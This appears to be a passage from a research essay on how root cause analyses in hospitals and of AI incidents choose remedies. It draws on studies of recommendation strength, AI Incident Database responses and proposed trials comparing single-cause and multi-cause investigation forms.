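The best evidence that a longer list isn't enough comes from *Our first review*, in which Kwok, Mah and Pang (2020) examined 214 root cause analyses from Hong Kong's 43 public hospitals and institutes over two years. They graded the recommendations on a scale from the US Department of Veterans Affairs. A strong recommendation changes the equipment or the process so that the mistake is harder to make, while a weak one relies on people to remember or behave better.

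The hospitals had named 504 root causes, or about 2.4 per report. Kwok and colleagues classified 49 percent of these as system factors, 46 percent as staff behaviour and 4 percent as patient factors. Of the 760 recommendations, 2 percent were strong, 15 percent medium and 82 percent weak. Training and education accounted for 61 percent. The hospitals rarely recommended strong remedies, even though they had named several causes and about half of these were system factors.

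The category "system factors" is broader than its name suggests, though, because it includes 87 causes under education and training, for which more training is the obvious remedy. Without them, system factors make up about a third of the total. Kwok and colleagues also noticed that reports that blamed staff behaviour generally recommended telling the department about the incident or retraining the people involved. So the kind of cause named seems to be related to the kind of remedy recommended, but the number of causes may matter much less.

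Other places have done somewhat better. In Victoria, Australia, Hibbert and colleagues (2018) graded 1,137 recommendations from 227 analyses on much the same scale. They found 8 percent strong, 44 percent medium and 48 percent weak. *Exploring the “Black Box” of Recommendation Generation* (Lea, Lawton and colleagues, 2023) combined 11 studies of hospital investigations, including the American, Hong Kong and Australian ones. Of the 3,262 recommendations that fitted the scale, 65 percent were weak and just under 7 percent were strong. Another 656 were too vague to classify.

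Rating a remedy "weak" is a prediction, not a measurement of how well it worked. Lea and colleagues point out that hospitals borrowed these rating scales largely from other industries, with little evidence that they work in health care. A remedy rated weak, such as training, could be the right one if staff had never learned to use a new device. The studies show that hospitals often choose remedies that safety researchers distrust, but they don't show that those remedies failed.

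### Whether the remedies prevent a repeat

Reviews have reached different conclusions about whether root cause analysis improves patient safety. *How Much of Root Cause Analysis Translates into Improved Patient Safety* (2020) covered 21 studies and found only two that showed, to some extent, that root cause analyses had made patients safer. In *Does root cause analysis improve patient safety?* (2022), Shah, Falconer and Cimiotti reviewed ten studies from US veterans' hospitals, all of which reported improvements after the hospitals acted on the analyses' recommendations.

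The two results conflict less than they seem to. Some of the 21 studies examined recommendations, audits or interviews, so they could hardly have shown a fall in harm. The ten studies from veterans' hospitals were all retrospective and measured success in different ways, and hospitals may be more willing to publish successes than failures. The reviews suggest that acting on an investigation can help, but they don't show how often it does. They also don't compare investigations that named one cause with those that named several.

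Even a perfect diagnosis could show little benefit if the follow-up is poor. Peerally and colleagues cite estimates that hospitals carry out 45 to 70 percent of the actions they plan. *Systematic exploration of local reviews of the care of maternal deaths* (2019) examined 140 hospital reviews from the UK and Ireland. The reviewers proposed actions in 88 percent of them, but only 55 percent gave a deadline and a responsible person, and only 14 percent included an audit. More than a third contained no sign that the reviewers had considered contributory factors. In those hospitals, a better rule for choosing between causes would have helped only a little.

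### Evidence from AI incidents

*From Incidents to Insights* is the closest thing to a study of what people do after an AI incident. It analysed the 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database in March 2025, along with 4,743 related reports. The database's editors had tagged 163 of these reports as responses, a tag meant for official statements from the system's developer or deployer. But 97 percent of the tagged reports were something else, such as the reactions of victims and legislators or remarks that a company had given to a journalist.

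Only five reports qualified. One was Microsoft's blog post about Tay, a chatbot that began posting racist messages within a day of its launch in 2016. Another concerned a security robot that ran into a toddler in a shopping centre. The organisations said they intended to learn and improve, but according to the study they published nothing about what they were learning or would do differently. An outside developer trying to avoid the same mistake would have learned almost nothing from these statements, no matter how many causes the database could record.

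The less official remarks often blamed somebody else. When a hospital found that an algorithm for predicting sepsis made far more errors than its developer had advertised, a spokesperson for the developer said that customers could adapt the model to their own practice. Under the four labels, this moves the cause from "algorithm" to "deployment". It also changes who has something to learn, since the hospital has to adjust its settings and the developer has less reason to examine the error rate.

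Some kinds of incident recur. The database contained 41 Tesla crashes among the incidents where a large technology company built and deployed the system and users were harmed. It also had seven incidents in which police used ShotSpotter, a product that locates gunfire from sound recordings. The number of Teslas on the road grew, and a few contributors supplied many of the database's reports, so these repeats don't prove that nobody learned from earlier incidents.

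Repeated incidents can change which cause people name. People often blame the human driver when an automated car crashes. But after a Tesla on Autopilot hit a parked police car in California, a journalist noted that this was the third reported collision with a parked emergency vehicle and asked why Tesla was "allowed to provide a system it admits is a beta". People can easily attribute one such crash to an inattentive driver, but after three they look for something the crashes have in common. The pattern would have been harder to see if each record had contained only "driver error".

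Lawmakers may also focus only on whoever was blamed. In 2023, students at a high school in Westfield, New Jersey, reportedly circulated AI-generated nude images of more than 30 girls. State politicians promised a law against making and sharing such images, and members of Congress reintroduced a bill to criminalize sharing them. *From Incidents to Insights* argues that the debate over deepfakes concentrated on the perpetrators and neglected the social media companies, whose platforms let people share such material under a pseudonym without declaring where it came from. The federal bill would also have required AI tools to disclose that an image was generated, so it went slightly beyond punishing perpetrators.

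Other organisations fixed something other than what they had blamed, or fixed more than that. Amazon attributed the Kiro outage to misconfigured access controls, but it also began requiring peer review. In Detroit, facial recognition contributed to three false arrests, and the police changed how officers use the software after one of the victims won a lawsuit. Such rules can help even if the software becomes no more accurate.

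An organisation can therefore still learn from an incident when the public label is misleading, because it can act on what it knows privately. Other organisations have only the label, so a company that read "user error" might conclude that its own coding agent needed no independent review, even though Amazon itself did not act on that conclusion.

### The cost of a long list

Recording every cause also has drawbacks. The 214 Hong Kong reports led to 760 recommendations in two years, and someone had to follow up on each. *Mind the gap between recommendation and implementation* (Wrigstad, Bergström and Gustafson, 2014) covers 55 investigations at a Swedish university hospital, which produced 289 recommendations. A manager who receives five recommendations after every incident may carry out the cheapest ones, such as putting up a poster instead of paying for a redesign.

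Long lists also make it harder to set priorities. *From Incidents to Insights* describes Carl Macrae's 2022 study of the Tempe crash, the first in which a self-driving car killed a pedestrian. Macrae identified 24 sources of risk, ranging from technology to organisation and culture. The list is valuable to someone designing a safety programme from scratch, but a team with time for only three changes would still need to know which three to make. Peerally and colleagues warn that hospitals which prioritise badly may spend a lot on preventing one very rare event and neglect the conditions behind many others.

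Accountability may also suffer. If nine factors contributed to an incident and a different team is responsible for each, every team can blame the other eight. Peerally and colleagues call this "the problem of many hands". In hospitals, suppliers of drugs and equipment are responsible for some of the factors, and the hospital has little control over them, so investigators may assign the whole problem to the hospital. A company that builds its product on another firm's AI model is in a similar position, because it can add a filter or a reviewer but can't retrain the model.

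These are good reasons for a short list of actions, but weaker reasons for a short list of causes. An investigator could record nine causes, recommend two changes, and give each change an owner and a deadline. The record would show which causes the organisation had decided not to address, and outsiders could question that decision. If the record named only one cause, outsiders could not tell whether the other eight were unimportant, too expensive to fix or never investigated.

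The drawbacks of long lists have also been mostly argued for, not measured, so far. Neither Peerally and colleagues nor the reviews of recommendations measured whether hospitals carry out fewer remedies when they list more causes. The Hong Kong reports list an average of 2.4 causes each, too few to test what happens with 20.

### The comparison that would settle it

Researchers could test whether naming a single cause does harm by randomly assigning investigation teams to one of two forms. Teams would record the same evidence on both forms, but would name a single cause on one and every contributing factor on the other. The researchers would then compare which remedies the teams chose, how many they carried out, and how often similar incidents happened again. They would need to adjust for how much each organisation used the system, because a chatbot with twice as many users will usually fail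 more often.

Such a trial would have to be large. Suppose a similar incident follows within a year in 20 percent of cases under one form and 15 percent under the other. With the usual 5 percent significance level and 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference, the trial would need about 900 incidents in each group, nearly as many as the AI Incident Database held in total in March 2025. It would need even more if whole teams, rather than single incidents, were assigned to each form.

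Researchers would also have to agree on what counts as a repeat. *Prioritising recommendations following analyses of adverse events in healthcare* (2020) argues that how often similar events recur is a better measure of learning than the total number of events, which can rise simply because people report more. Lea and colleagues are more doubtful of this measure because hospitals' reporting systems miss most incidents. Sidhu and colleagues call it an open problem whether a recurring AI failure should count as one incident or many.

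Nobody appears to have run a trial that varied the number of causes assigned to an incident, in health care or for AI. Kellogg and colleagues wrote in 2017 that no trials had tested the effectiveness of root cause analysis or its remedies, and the later reviews don't report one that varied the number of causes. *From Root Cause Analysis to Systems Thinking* (2026) is one of the closest attempts. It compares reports from one mental health organisation's older root cause analyses with reports from its newer investigations, which look at the whole system of care.

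That comparison can't isolate the effect of naming a single cause, because the two kinds of investigation differ in much more than the number of causes they name. Its tool for grading reports also gives credit for identifying system factors rather than human error, which favours the newer method. The tool ranks recommendations by their expected effectiveness and doesn't measure whether patients came to less harm.

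A smaller experiment would be practical for AI agents now. Researchers could take failed runs that they can replay and give the same logs to two groups of engineers. One group would also get a single cause, and the other would get a list of contributing factors. Each engineer would propose one fix, which the researchers would test on the original task and on similar tasks the engineer had not seen. The results on the new tasks would show whether the engineer had learned something general or had only fixed one run. Researchers would learn little about budgets, staffing or safety culture, but they could finish the experiment in weeks without waiting for another accident.
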